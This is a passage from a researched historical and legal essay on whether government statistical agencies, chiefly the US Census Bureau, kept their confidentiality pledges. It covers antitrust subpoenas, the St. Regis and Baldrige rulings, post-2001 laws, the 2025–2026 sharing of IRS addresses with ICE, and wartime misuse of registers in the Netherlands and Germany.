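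In April 1958 the Justice Department asked for copies of individual companies' returns for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny pointed out that a few large firms accounted for most of the output, so the statistics would be worthless if even one of them refused to answer. He suggested that the prosecutors subpoena the companies instead. That would have given prosecutors a lawful way to get the evidence without involving the survey, and the companies could have contested the demand in court. On May 29 a grand jury in Alexandria, Virginia, indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to fix prices, and by the summer Ankeny again had orders to cooperate.

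The budget bureau's statistical office had been watching for a year. In August its head, Raymond Bowman, asked both departments to meet him before anyone released more information, but meetings that autumn settled nothing. On November 28 his colleague Peyton Stapp conceded defeat in a memo to the deputy budget director, Elmer Staats. Stapp did not want to send a letter of protest that nobody was prepared to back up, or to put even reluctant agreement in writing, so he would telephone the Interior Department and withdraw the objection. His office would then issue a general policy against using statistical reports for law enforcement, regulation or taxation, worded to avoid drawing attention to any earlier case. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," he wrote, because the news would damage the whole statistical system.

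Staats doubted that the office had the authority even for that, and proposed a statement that would merely discourage law enforcement agencies from asking.

In February 1960 a judge in Tulsa acquitted the companies of the antitrust charges as soon as the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the dispute over the bureau's data played any part in the trial. The release still went unacknowledged in 1975, when Joseph Duncan, then in charge of federal statistical policy, told the American Statistical Association that he knew of no instance in which the government's statisticians had breached a pledge of confidentiality. Ankeny might have said that this was true of his own staff, who had fought the release and lost, but the oil companies had no reason to care which officials had broken the pledge.

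### The copy in the company's files

The Census Bureau was getting similar requests and had a statute to cite in response. In 1953 the FTC's chairman, Edward Howrey, complained to a committee reviewing the census programs that the bureau gave his agency only what it gave the general public. The committee thought the bureau was too rigid about lists of business names and addresses and could reasonably share them for statistical purposes, but it rejected opening the returns themselves.

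Edward Goldfield, an assistant director of the bureau in the 1950s, described one of these encounters in a 1991 interview. FTC officials brought a list of companies whose census returns they wanted to see. He told them to check with their own lawyers, who confirmed that he was right to refuse. He then suggested that the FTC copy the census form, put its own name on it and send it to the companies, since it had the power to compel answers. The officials objected that companies answered the census honestly because they expected no harm from it, and would be far more guarded with a regulator. They wanted to "walk into court and wave a copy of a census questionnaire".

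Goldfield was recalling the conversation more than thirty years later, and he clearly thought the FTC was on a fishing expedition. But if his account is fair, the FTC agreed with the statisticians that secrecy produced honest answers, even though its own plan would have put that honesty at risk.

The FTC then began to subpoena the companies' own copies of their census forms. The Census Bureau sent each firm an extra copy, marked "Keep this copy for your files", so that the firm and the bureau could look at the same figures if a question came up. The companies went to court over the subpoenas. In 1960 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled for Beatrice Foods, finding that the United States "has given its word and should be permitted to keep it". Later that year the Second Circuit ruled against the St. Regis Paper Company, which the FTC was investigating over its purchases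 of other firms.

While the St. Regis appeal was pending, the census director, Richard Scammon, learned that the antitrust division planned to subpoena a census form from a banana company. In June 1961 he wrote to the Justice Department to ask it to drop the plan. He said the two court cases had made businesses suspicious, and wrote, "We are now lacking reports from some of our largest companies." The missing reports affected a few of the bureau's basic series, and he also saw growing reluctance to answer voluntary surveys. The bureau needed firms to send early estimates before their accounts were audited and without having lawyers study each answer.

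Scammon was trying to win an argument, and he did not say how many reports were missing, then or in earlier years. Still, his letter describes reports that were already missing, whereas Ankeny could only predict such losses. The timing also fits, because the census disputes were in open court and the Bureau of Mines affair had stayed secret. If firms withhold answers when they learn of a breach, a secret breach would not have that effect. Stapp wanted to keep quiet for this reason, and it gives officials a practical reason to hide a broken promise.

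### Six votes to three

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the conflict between the appeals courts in the FTC's favor. The Commerce Department and the Bureau of the Budget thought the law protected companies' own copies of their census reports, while the FTC and the antitrust division disagreed. The Solicitor General, though arguing for the side that wanted the copies, told the Court that on balance he believed the law protected them.

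Justice Tom Clark, writing for the majority, held that section 9 of Title 13 restricted only what Commerce Department officials could do with reports they held. It did not make the information in the reports secret everywhere. The bureau had printed on the form that the report could not be used for "taxation, investigation or regulation", and President Hoover had repeated Taft's assurances in his 1929 proclamation, but Clark found that neither assurance could extend the statute. When Congress wanted to shield similar reports from subpoenas, it did so explicitly, as with reports on railroad accidents. Clark also compared the forms to tax returns, which the tax authorities had to keep confidential although courts could order taxpayers to produce their own copies.

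Clark added that the FTC could demand the same information directly from St. Regis, so the census form only saved the agency some trouble. This argument is less convincing than the rest. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's history of census confidentiality, the forms often contained estimates that interested the FTC but did not appear in a firm's accounting records.

Justice Hugo Black, joined by Charles Whittaker and Potter Stewart, accepted that nobody had literally promised to stop other agencies from obtaining the companies' copies. But he thought this was irrelevant and accused the government of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise". The Census Bureau did not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so he reasoned that a promise not to use its forms for those purposes meant something only if it bound the agencies that did.

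Clark's papers suggest that census confidentiality was not the majority's main concern. Clark, who had worked in the antitrust division and been Attorney General under President Truman, sent his colleagues an eight-page memo. Seven of those pages dealt with how St. Regis had obstructed the FTC and whether it should pay the penalty of $100 a day. Chief Justice Earl Warren was undecided about the copies but did not think the issue "so terribly important", since a company that wanted to thwart the FTC could destroy them. That was true, but the bureau would then have lost the copies it used to clear up doubtful figures.

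### Congress chooses secrecy

Clark had written that Congress could amend the statute, and within months several members had introduced bills to do so. The committee heard from dozens of witnesses in the summer of 1962. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted Congress to do the opposite and repeal the secrecy of the original returns as well. He argued that if the Census Bureau held evidence that a company had broken the antitrust laws, the agencies that enforced those laws should have it. He compared the existing arrangement to a game of "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government. He suspected that the statistical agencies were protecting themselves, and named the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Mines and the Bureau of the Budget among the worst offenders in what he called a climate of secrecy.

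Celler had a reasonable case, since monopolies harm people who never see a census form and it costs money to investigate from scratch what another office already knows. But his argument depended on companies continuing to report accurately. Scammon told the committee that once companies knew the bureau could use their answers against them, it would get reports as dubious "as the imagination of man can devise". Business groups and economists supported him, and the subcommittee handling the bills declined to repeal the secrecy of the returns.

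President Kennedy signed the amendment on October 15, 1962. It prohibits government agencies from requiring a firm or a person to hand over a retained copy of a census report, except for the Commerce Secretary's own census work. It also added the phrase "immune from legal process" to section 9, and it keeps the copies out of evidence unless the respondent consents. The amendment closed the route that the FTC had used, but it did not extend to other agencies' surveys.

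### A search warrant in Colorado Springs

On the afternoon of August 13, 1980, four FBI agents arrived at the Census Bureau's district office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize documents that included completed questionnaires. They were investigating claims that census workers had falsified forms and committed payroll fraud. An employee alerted the regional office in Denver and tried to convince the agents that their warrant did not override Title 13. A supervisor arrived about 90 minutes later, and the news soon reached the bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, who tracked down the FBI's director, William Webster, at a restaurant in Washington. After several phone calls, they agreed that the questionnaires would stay in the bureau's custody while officials worked out the details.

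The bureau stored the forms in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and a local census official held the other. Only sworn census staff could go inside, and an FBI agent stood at the door while it was unlocked. The bureau then brought in experienced interviewers from outside the Denver area to question the same households again. Staff compared the new answers with the old ones and reported the significant discrepancies without revealing any confidential information, so the FBI could learn whether the forms were false without reading them.

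This suited the case because the suspects were the people who had filled in the forms, not the households the forms described. It would not have worked for an investigator who wanted to know what a particular household had said. No court had to decide whether a search warrant overrides section 9, so that question remained open.

The details come from the Census Bureau, which has a stake in how the story is told. *The Census Bureau Goes All Out to Protect Your Privacy* (1999), its leaflet for the 2000 census, described the search under the claim that the bureau had an "unbroken record" of protecting privacy. The wartime record shows that the bureau's slogans are not good evidence. The longer account in the bureau's official history is more reliable because it cites internal documents and press reports from 1980, including one by the Associated Press.

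### Cities that wanted to correct the count

The 1980 census showed population losses during the 1970s in Essex County, New Jersey, which includes Newark, and in the city of Denver. Both governments believed the Census Bureau had recorded occupied homes as vacant. Legislative seats and federal grants depend on the count, so they asked for the bureau's address lists to check it. Essex County sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and Denver sought the lists through discovery in its lawsuit.

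The local governments had a much more sympathetic case than the FTC because they wanted to improve the statistics and had no interest in any individual household. Two federal trial judges ordered the bureau to release the information, with safeguards. In Denver's case, the bureau could strip out the names, city staff would swear an oath of secrecy, and nobody could use the lists for anything except correcting the census.

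In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requests. It held that the ban on disclosing raw census data covered the address lists, even though the bureau had first compiled them from commercial mailing lists and postal checks. The statute gave the bureau no discretion to release such data, even to cities that would use it only for statistics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court denying addresses in local census challenges*, the decision affected some 40 other lawsuits over the count.

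The ruling gave the firewall its strongest support from a court, though it hurt places that the bureau may have undercounted. But both suits were civil, so the justices did not have to consider a criminal investigation like the one in Colorado Springs.

### The Justice Department rules for itself

Energy companies had much weaker protection. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, required 27 of them to answer 7,200 individual requests for information about their operations. The department gave this data on request to other agencies, including the antitrust offices of the Justice Department and the FTC. Justice Lewis Powell described the practice in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's refusal to hear the companies' challenge, *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981).

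By the end of the decade the EIA was taking a firmer line. Heating oil prices jumped in December 1989 and oil prices rose again during the Persian Gulf crisis, and the Justice Department asked for individual companies' data to investigate possible price-fixing. The EIA refused, arguing that a statistical agency's data should not be used for law enforcement. The department closed its investigation without the data but later reopened it. According to a later EIA notice, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on March 20, 1991, that the Federal Energy Administration Act required the EIA to provide company-specific data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use, including prosecutors.

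The department's own lawyers had thus decided whether it was entitled to the records it wanted. This does not by itself make the ruling wrong, and lawyers in the same department had sided with the Census Bureau in 1930 and again in the St. Regis case, even though this frustrated other officials. But the EIA had lost its dispute without a judge hearing it, and Anderson and Seltzer found that its website still posted the ruling as policy until 2005. The agency later moved some of its work under CIPSEA, and its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists 11 surveys that had this protection in 2018.

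### Why some refusals held

Goldfield and Ankeny both refused requests from antitrust investigators in the same decade, but only Goldfield's refusal held. He could refuse the FTC because section 9 left nobody in the Commerce Department free to agree to its request. The Interior Department's pledge left the decision to its secretary, and an Attorney General with influence over the president could get the secretary to reverse it. However, a statute doesn't protect records if its wording favors disclosure, as the EIA found.

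Physical control of the records also mattered. Until 1962, even if the bureau guarded its own files perfectly, investigators could get the same answers from a copy that a company had kept. In Colorado Springs, Barabba's first concern was to keep the forms in his staff's custody, and the rest of the compromise depended on that.

It is harder to say how much support from superiors matters on its own. Ankeny won while the Interior Department backed him and lost when it stopped, and the employee in Colorado Springs needed Barabba to reach someone who could call off the agents. But superiors find it easier to stand firm when the law gives them no choice, and with so few cases it is difficult to separate the effect of their support from that of the law. The sample is also skewed toward officials who resisted. Historians can reconstruct the Bureau of Mines affair because Ankeny kept objecting in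 writing for more than a year, whereas an agency head who agreed at the first request would have left a much thinner file.

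## Has the American firewall held since 2001?

Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress opened one set of statistical records to investigators through section 508 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The Education Department held the records. Its National Center for Education Statistics surveys students, teachers and schools, and had its own confidentiality statute.

Section 508 let the Attorney General, or a designated senior official, ask a court to order the Secretary of Education to hand over confidential records for certain terrorism investigations and prosecutions. The proceeding was ex parte, so the judge heard only the government's side. With an order, Justice Department officials could "retain, disseminate, and use" the records for official purposes connected with the case, despite the confidentiality rules. Congress repealed the section in 2002 but put a similar power in another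 law.

This exception was much narrower than the wartime section 1402, which involved no judge. But a teenager who answered a federal survey about her school no longer had an unconditional promise that only statisticians would use her answers, and she could not have opposed a court order to release them.

There is no public record of anyone using the power. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel described it in detail in a 2010 opinion without mentioning any orders. This is only weak evidence that the power had gone unused, because the lawyers were comparing statutes and had no reason to list cases.

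### The immigration law of 1996

Congress never gave terrorism investigators similar access to census returns. The danger to census confidentiality came from broadly worded information-sharing laws, which did not mention the census but might have covered it.

A 1996 law said that, notwithstanding any other law, no federal, state or local "government entity or official" could stop another from sending the immigration service information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status. Read literally, the law could have prevented the Census Bureau from disciplining a clerk who mailed immigration officers a list of the noncitizens in a county. Andrew Pincus, the Commerce Department's general counsel, asked about it on May 14, 1999, less than a year before the next census, and received an answer four days later.

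The Office of Legal Counsel's *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* (1999) argued that the act's ban on restricting communication with immigration officers was aimed at bodies such as a city council that silenced its police or a federal agency that adopted its own secrecy rule. Applying the ban to Congress made little sense, because no Congress can forbid a later one to pass a law. The opinion also rejected the reading that the ban canceled only the federal confidentiality statutes that already existed in 1996. The same words would then have applied to past and future state laws but only to past federal ones, which seemed too strange to be what Congress meant. Section 9 of Title 13 therefore survived.

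They also relied on an older rule of interpretation, that a law reduces census secrecy only if Congress makes that clear. In 1944, while the Commerce Department was supplying census records to war agencies under section 1402, the Acting Attorney General decided that a law giving the Archivist custody of federal records did not allow him to release census returns. In 1958, Judge Edward Weinfeld refused to order the release of census reports that the Justice Department wanted for its case against Bethlehem Steel, because he found no "clear Congressional grant" of access. The rule does not protect census records when Congress clearly authorizes their release.

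After passing the immigration law, Congress had amended section 9 twice in 1997, adding exceptions for other purposes but none for immigration. On the other side, the Justice Department had asked Congress in July 1997 to state expressly that the immigration law left section 9 intact, and Congress had not done so. The lawyers gave this no weight, because legislators can ignore a proposal for many reasons. But the request suggests that the department saw some room for doubt.

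The reasoning protects only secrecy rules that Congress wrote. A federal agency that promised confidentiality on its own authority, as the Bureau of Mines did in the 1950s, could not have used that promise to stop its staff from passing on immigration information. The Office of Legal Counsel also overstated the census law at one point, when it wrote that section 9 made census information immune from legal process. That phrase covers only the copies that respondents keep.

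### "Any tangible things"

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act posed a harder problem. It let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things", including books, records and papers, for certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Completed census forms are tangible things, so as the 2010 census approached, the Commerce Department asked whether the Act could force its Secretary to hand over census answers.

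The Justice Department was divided on this. The National Security Division argued that a court might be able to compel the Secretary under section 215. The FBI, whose officials would have made the applications, and the Civil Rights Division agreed with the Commerce Department that the Act did not override census secrecy. The Criminal Division offered no view.

On January 4, 2010, the Office of Legal Counsel rejected the National Security Division's position. The division had cited a clause requiring courts to give the Act's provisions "the maximum effect permitted by law", but the office replied that the clause applied only if a court had held part of the Act invalid or unenforceable. The office conceded that "any tangible things" could be read to include census records, but it applied the presumption from its 1999 opinion, which it traced through more than sixty years of executive branch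 practice. In 1962, for example, the Acting Attorney General had held that section 9 protected answers to voluntary census surveys, even though Congress had removed the wording that expressly protected them.

The best evidence for this reading was section 508 of the same Act, in which Congress opened the Education Department's records by naming them and setting aside the specific statutes that protected them. Congress knew how to write such a provision but wrote none for the census. When it later renewed the Act, it required senior FBI approval for section 215 applications seeking certain sensitive records, such as library, firearms, tax, educational and medical files. Census returns were not on the list, and the office thought Congress would have included them if it had believed the FBI could get them.

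The 2001 debates support the National Security Division's position better than the clause it cited. Senator Russ Feingold proposed an amendment that would have exempted from section 215 any records protected by other federal or state laws on investigators' access. Senator Orrin Hatch objected that this would make terrorism investigations harder, and the amendment failed. One could conclude that the Senate expected section 215 to override confidentiality laws in general. The office answered that nobody in the debate had mentioned the census, and that a change this large would have drawn comment. That answer is persuasive if one already accepts that Congress must state such a change clearly.

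The opinion was deliberately narrow, covering only census information in the Commerce Department's possession. It left open whether section 215 overrode other confidentiality laws, and did not address what investigators might learn by intercepting communications or going to the people who had supplied the answers. Section 215 lapsed for new investigations in March 2020, so this dispute matters less now, but the presumption is still the census's main defense against future broadly worded laws.

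That defense depends partly on whether the Justice Department continues to accept it. In 2018 Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked whether the department still agreed with the 2010 opinion. The question went to John Gore, the acting head of the Civil Rights Division, who had been involved in the department's request for a citizenship question on the 2020 census. According to Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality*, Gore's chief of staff, Ben Aguiñaga, advised him in June not to "say too much there", in case the issues came up "later for renewed debate".

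Gore told Congress that the department would abide by all laws protecting the confidentiality of census responses. This avoided Gomez's question, which was what the department thought those laws required. Eight years earlier, Gore's division had supported the Census Bureau's view.

The email became public in a lawsuit over the citizenship question. Sasha Samberg-Champion, who had worked in the division, was reluctant to infer the department's intentions from it, but noted that officials could have offered reassurance and declined to. Samberg-Champion said an actual reconsideration of the 2010 opinion would be "a big deal"; none has become public.

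### Tax records and the limits of a gateway

In 2025 the Trump administration began combining records that federal agencies had collected for separate purposes. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team set up by Elon Musk, did much of the early work. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organization, listed agencies from which DOGE had sought information useful for immigration enforcement, such as home and work addresses. The list, reproduced in NewsNation's *White House tapping into federal, state, local databases for immigrant info*, includes the Postal Service and the departments of housing, education and veterans' affairs.

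Title 13 does not protect the files those agencies keep for their own work. Officials use these files to decide individual cases, such as whether a veteran qualifies for a benefit, so the files were never on the statistical side of the firewall. Other laws restrict their use, and the most important test of those laws has involved tax returns.

After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing returns with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, covers federal criminal cases unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and the IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case, who may use it only for that purpose.

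In 2025 the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, agreed on a procedure for requests for taxpayers' addresses. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS used a computer to match the names and taxpayer numbers in ICE's file with its own records. For these matches, it did not check the addresses ICE had supplied, and required only that the address field contain a five- or nine-digit number, like a zip code. Some entries read "Unknown Address", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

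The IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses, and a government lawyer told a judge that a single ICE employee had received them. In February 2026, the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests were deficient and estimated that this affected fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses it had released. Four rulings had followed by September.

| Date | Court | Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | Federal district court, Washington, D.C. | Matching procedure | IRS may share records only in strict compliance with the tax code |
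| February 5, 2026 | Federal district court, Massachusetts | Addresses ICE already held | ICE and its parent department may not view or use them |
| February 24, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | The agreement itself | No injunction, because the agreement is probably lawful |
| September 8, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Matching procedure | November injunction upheld |

The judges followed the wording of the gateway in both appeals court decisions, though the results look contradictory. In February the plaintiffs argued that Congress never intended an exception for criminal cases to supply addresses on such a scale, but the court would not add a limit missing from the text. The tax code protects an address less than the rest of a return, so a proper request is enough to obtain one.

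In September the court found that the procedure had probably broken two of the written conditions, because it did not require ICE to supply a real address or the recipients to be working on the case. The administration complained that the injunction hampered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters).

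A gateway written for single investigations can therefore permit a mass request if the agency meets each condition. The First Circuit, which is hearing the Massachusetts case, seemed more worried by this. At an October hearing, its judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target almost anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

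The courts also acted late. ICE already had the addresses by the time of the November decision in *CTR v IRS* (2025). The judge found that the IRS had abandoned a policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging the change or considering the people who had relied on that policy. A ban on further sharing could not retrieve the addresses, so the Massachusetts order against using them mattered.

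An injunction does not always prevent a transfer either. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, admitted giving ICE a spreadsheet that a court order had forbidden it to share. The spreadsheet included people living in the country lawfully. ICE had already begun converting it for use in its enforcement systems, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). Two days after the admission, ICE asked for the records of nearly 6,000 refugees in Minnesota.

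None of this breached Title 13, but it may affect the census. Some current and former Census Bureau workers told NPR that the administration's handling of data had made it harder to get people to answer surveys (Michigan Public, 2025).

### Pressure on the Census Bureau

A breach of Title 13 means breaking section 9's limits on the use, publication or inspection of identifiable census records. By that test, the tables on Arab Americans that the Census Bureau gave customs officials after 2001 were not breaches, because they named nobody. No breach since 2001 has become public, but the bureau has come under more political pressure than at any time since the 1940s.

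*Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commerce Department was promoting an effort to break down data silos, the barriers that keep one office from using another's files. Some of this is compatible with the firewall. That month, in a notice quoted by Census State Data Centers (2026), the Census Bureau invited public comment on a proposal to share certain business data with the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Congress authorized this sharing, and both agencies produce statistics. Giving the department's export control officials access to census returns would violate section 9.

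A harder case arose in August, when the bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election*. Its staff had matched a commercial copy of the public voter rolls with immigration, visa and Social Security records. They reported that more than 128 million records belonged to citizens and more than 24,000, or about one in 5,300, to people who were not citizens at the time. President Trump presented the report as support for his claim to have won the election, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the bureau would examine another 32 million records.

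The published figures are totals, and a count of noncitizen voters can meet the legal definition of a statistical purpose. But to produce that count, the bureau must have marked individual voter records as belonging to noncitizens. It is a crime for noncitizens to vote in federal elections, so a prosecutor could use the same file as a list of suspects. Under the Privacy Protection Study Commission's test, the statisticians would gain nothing from knowing who these people were, but other parts of the government might.

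Section 9 protects information "furnished under" Title 13, and one could dispute whether that includes voter rolls bought from a vendor and records borrowed from other agencies. The Supreme Court's *Baldrige* decision supports protection, because the Court protected address lists that the bureau had first compiled from commercial sources. But the immigration agencies have their own copies of much of the data, and Title 13 would not stop them from buying the voter rolls and repeating the match.

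On August 21, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the department for records about the report. CREW's *Expedited Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked whether outsiders had worked on the report, whether they had the special sworn status that the law requires, and whether anyone had sent personal data to ICE, the Justice Department or the White House. It also asked for any internal analysis of whether the work was a "statistical use". CREW did not claim to have found an unlawful disclosure.

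Ten days later NPR reported that the department had deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy after a Census Bureau report with ties to a think tank aligned with Trump (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). In June, Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, the administration had already banned the bureau from adding statistical noise to protect privacy.

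A stronger safeguard is the Office of Management and Budget's 2024 regulation, often called the Trust Regulation, which requires departments to support their statistical agencies' independence and duty of confidentiality. It was still in force in September, according to *Commerce Quietly Removed Key Safeguards for Census Statistics* (Davis, 2026), a short online note summarizing an economics newsletter. Davis adds that the Commerce Department's new integrity policy replaced public annual reports with confidential ones, so outsiders may find it harder to tell whether the department is complying. This administration or a later one could also rewrite the regulation without asking Congress.

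Rules like these depend on staff who know them and are willing to cite them to a superior, or to the FBI, as an employee did in Colorado Springs in 1980. In 2025 the administration encouraged employees across the government to resign, and experienced staff are hard to replace in this work.

The Census Bureau may soon hold more data that immigration officers want. In September 2026 the administration proposed a 2030 census plan that could leave out millions of immigrants because of their legal status, according to ABC News' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026). CREW (2026) objected in October to the plan's collection of data on legal status. If the bureau linked that status to names and addresses, it would have a list more useful for deportations than the one ICE tried to assemble from tax returns. The census advocate Howard Fienberg objected that the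 United States had never been "a country that knows everything about everyone", according to Federal News Network's *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* (2026).

There is no publicly documented request by an immigration or security agency for individual census returns since 2001. In a February 2026 letter to Lutnick and the Census Bureau's George Cook, House Oversight Democrats (2026) accused the Department of Homeland Security of planning to obtain sensitive records from other agencies illegally. They cited Title 13's ban on disclosure but did not mention any request for census records in the passage making the accusation.

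Officials could have made such a request without the public learning of it. The Treasury's 1943 request for the Washington list did not become public for 64 years. The lack of a documented request is therefore only modestly reassuring, especially for the period since January 2025.

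## What does the record of other countries show?

In 1942 the Roosevelt administration had to ask Congress to suspend census secrecy before it could use the returns. Officials under Nazi rule used records against the people listed in them without a vote to lift secrecy. In West Germany in 1983, judges stopped the government from combining census answers with local administrative files. British law permits several kinds of disclosure and relies on the statistics office to refuse them.

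### The Dutch population register

Many European countries keep a population register, a file of all residents and their current addresses that officials update when someone is born, moves or dies. It is an administrative record because officials use it to find and deal with named people. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, warn against treating registers as having little to do with statistics. In many countries the statistical office set up or modernized the register and still uses it heavily.

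In the Netherlands, H. W. Methorst was both director general of the Central Bureau of Statistics and head of the inspectorate for the population register. In 1936 he and a colleague, the inspector J. L. Lentz, described their new card system to German readers in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*. Two years later Methorst reported that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research.

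Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. By early 1941 Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of the population register, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. According to a report from the occupation, reproduced by the German history education site Lernen aus der Geschichte, a compulsory registration recorded 139,787 Jews and 19,828 people whom the Nazis classed as partly Jewish. Lentz also designed an identity card that was almost impossible to forge, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Each card had a unique number. According to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, ordinary officers could detect almost perfect forgeries by checking this number against the local or national register.

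About 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the registers and identity cards played an important part in the arrests. Their best evidence is that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They argue that this was most likely because many refugees avoided registering. But the refugees had already fled the Nazis once, so they may also have been quicker to hide.

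A comparison of three countries cannot isolate the effect of a register. In *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*, the historian Ido de Haan criticizes explanations of the Dutch death toll based only on specifically Dutch characteristics. He argues that they leave out international factors, including the form German imperialism took in the Netherlands. The register made it easier to find people, but historians have not established how many of the deaths resulted from it.

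A statistical confidentiality law would not have done much to protect people listed in the Dutch population register from the German occupiers. The register's ordinary purpose was to find people, so the occupiers could use it without breaking a promise about statistics. They also controlled the government that would have enforced any such law. Recording less would have been safer. Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, and they have deliberately kept the register decentralized.

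Leaving out a question on ethnicity or religion deprives governments and minority groups of figures they use to document discrimination. Seltzer and Anderson describe another precaution, used in a sample survey on a sensitive subject. The organizers kept answers and identities in separate files and stored a third file linking the two in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order anyone to hand it over.

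### The German census of 1939

The German census of May 17, 1939, was a statistical inquiry that required each household to complete a supplementary card on ancestry and education. The card asked about Jewish grandparents as the Nuremberg race laws defined them. To get accurate answers, the authorities threatened heavy penalties but also promised that the enumerators would keep silent and that the cards would be used only for statistics. People could return them in a sealed envelope.

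Officials broke the promise. After the statisticians had finished, the cards from households that reported a Jewish grandparent went to police registration offices and then to the Reich Genealogical Office, which dealt with proof of ancestry. Because the law treated people differently according to their ancestry, this was plainly an enforcement use.

Nobody has proved that the police also used the cards to prepare deportations, though historians have often suspected it, Nicolai Zimmermann reports in *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, an article on the German Federal Archives' website. He considers it rather unlikely, mainly because the cards reached the registration offices only in April and May 1941, and the Genealogical Office from January 1942. Jutta Wietog, who wrote a book on censuses under the Nazis, also rejected the claim. She thought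 that earlier writers might have confused the cards with the *Volkskartei*, another population file that the authorities set up soon afterward, according to *1939 German census*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. She found that the statistical office had released information only case by case until it finished its work in March 1941.

The timing argument is not conclusive, because mass deportations from Germany began in October 1941, when local registration offices had already received the cards. The stronger argument is that the authorities could manage without the cards. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* lists Jewish communities' membership records, church records of converts, tax records and police registries among the sources that the Germans and their collaborators used. If Wietog and Zimmermann are right, the broken promise may have added little to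 what the police already knew. The people who had filled in the cards were still deceived, and the case-by-case releases were also breaches.

Most of the cards survived the war. They name about 277,500 people of Jewish ancestry, roughly 87 percent of the number in the official results. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, has used the cards to improve its memorial book of victims.

The evidence linking the census to persecution is stronger for the Soviet Union. Seltzer and Anderson cite research by Alain Blum confirming that officials several times used individual census records to select minorities for forced migration. By 1937, however, Stalin apparently got names from other files and used the census mainly for totals. States that want to find particular people usually have better tools than a census, which is out of date within months.

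The ten cases that Seltzer and Anderson collected, six of them from the Holocaust, include misuses and attempted misuses. During the war, the heads of the French and Norwegian statistical agencies proposed new data collections to serve both statistical and administrative purposes. Seltzer and Anderson found that career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate officials more than ideology or fear, though they warn that their cases may not be typical. Their finding still suggests that a safeguard that depends on statisticians' professional pride may fail when a persecuting government offers them a larger and more interesting project.

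### The 1983 census judgment

West Germany planned a full census for the spring of 1983, its first since 1970. People would have to answer questions about their homes, jobs, education and travel to work, and could be fined for refusing. The plan alarmed the public, and several groups of citizens brought constitutional complaints. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census on April 13 and ruled on December 15.

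The main dispute concerned section 9 of the Census Act, whose first paragraph let municipalities compare census answers with their own population registers and correct the registers where the two differed. The data included names, addresses, birth dates, marital status, nationality and whether a home was someone's main residence. The government wanted the official population figures to match the registers, partly because those figures affected parliamentary constituencies and the size of local councils. As a safeguard, lawmakers barred anyone from using what the comparison revealed to take measures against the person concerned.

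The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitutional protections of human dignity and free development of the personality. The right lets individuals decide, in principle, whether to disclose personal data and how others may use it. The judges feared that people who could not tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them" would avoid unusual behavior and might stay away from political meetings. The state could limit the right, but only for an overriding public interest, under a clear law, and no further than necessary.

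The court then treated administrative and statistical data differently. When an office collects personal data for administration, such as assessing tax, the law must state exactly what the office may use it for. That rule would severely hamper statistics, because planners cannot know in advance what questions they will want the figures to answer. So the judges allowed the state to collect census data for open-ended purposes, but made functional separation a constitutional requirement, meaning the state had to keep identifiable answers away from officials who make decisions about individuals.

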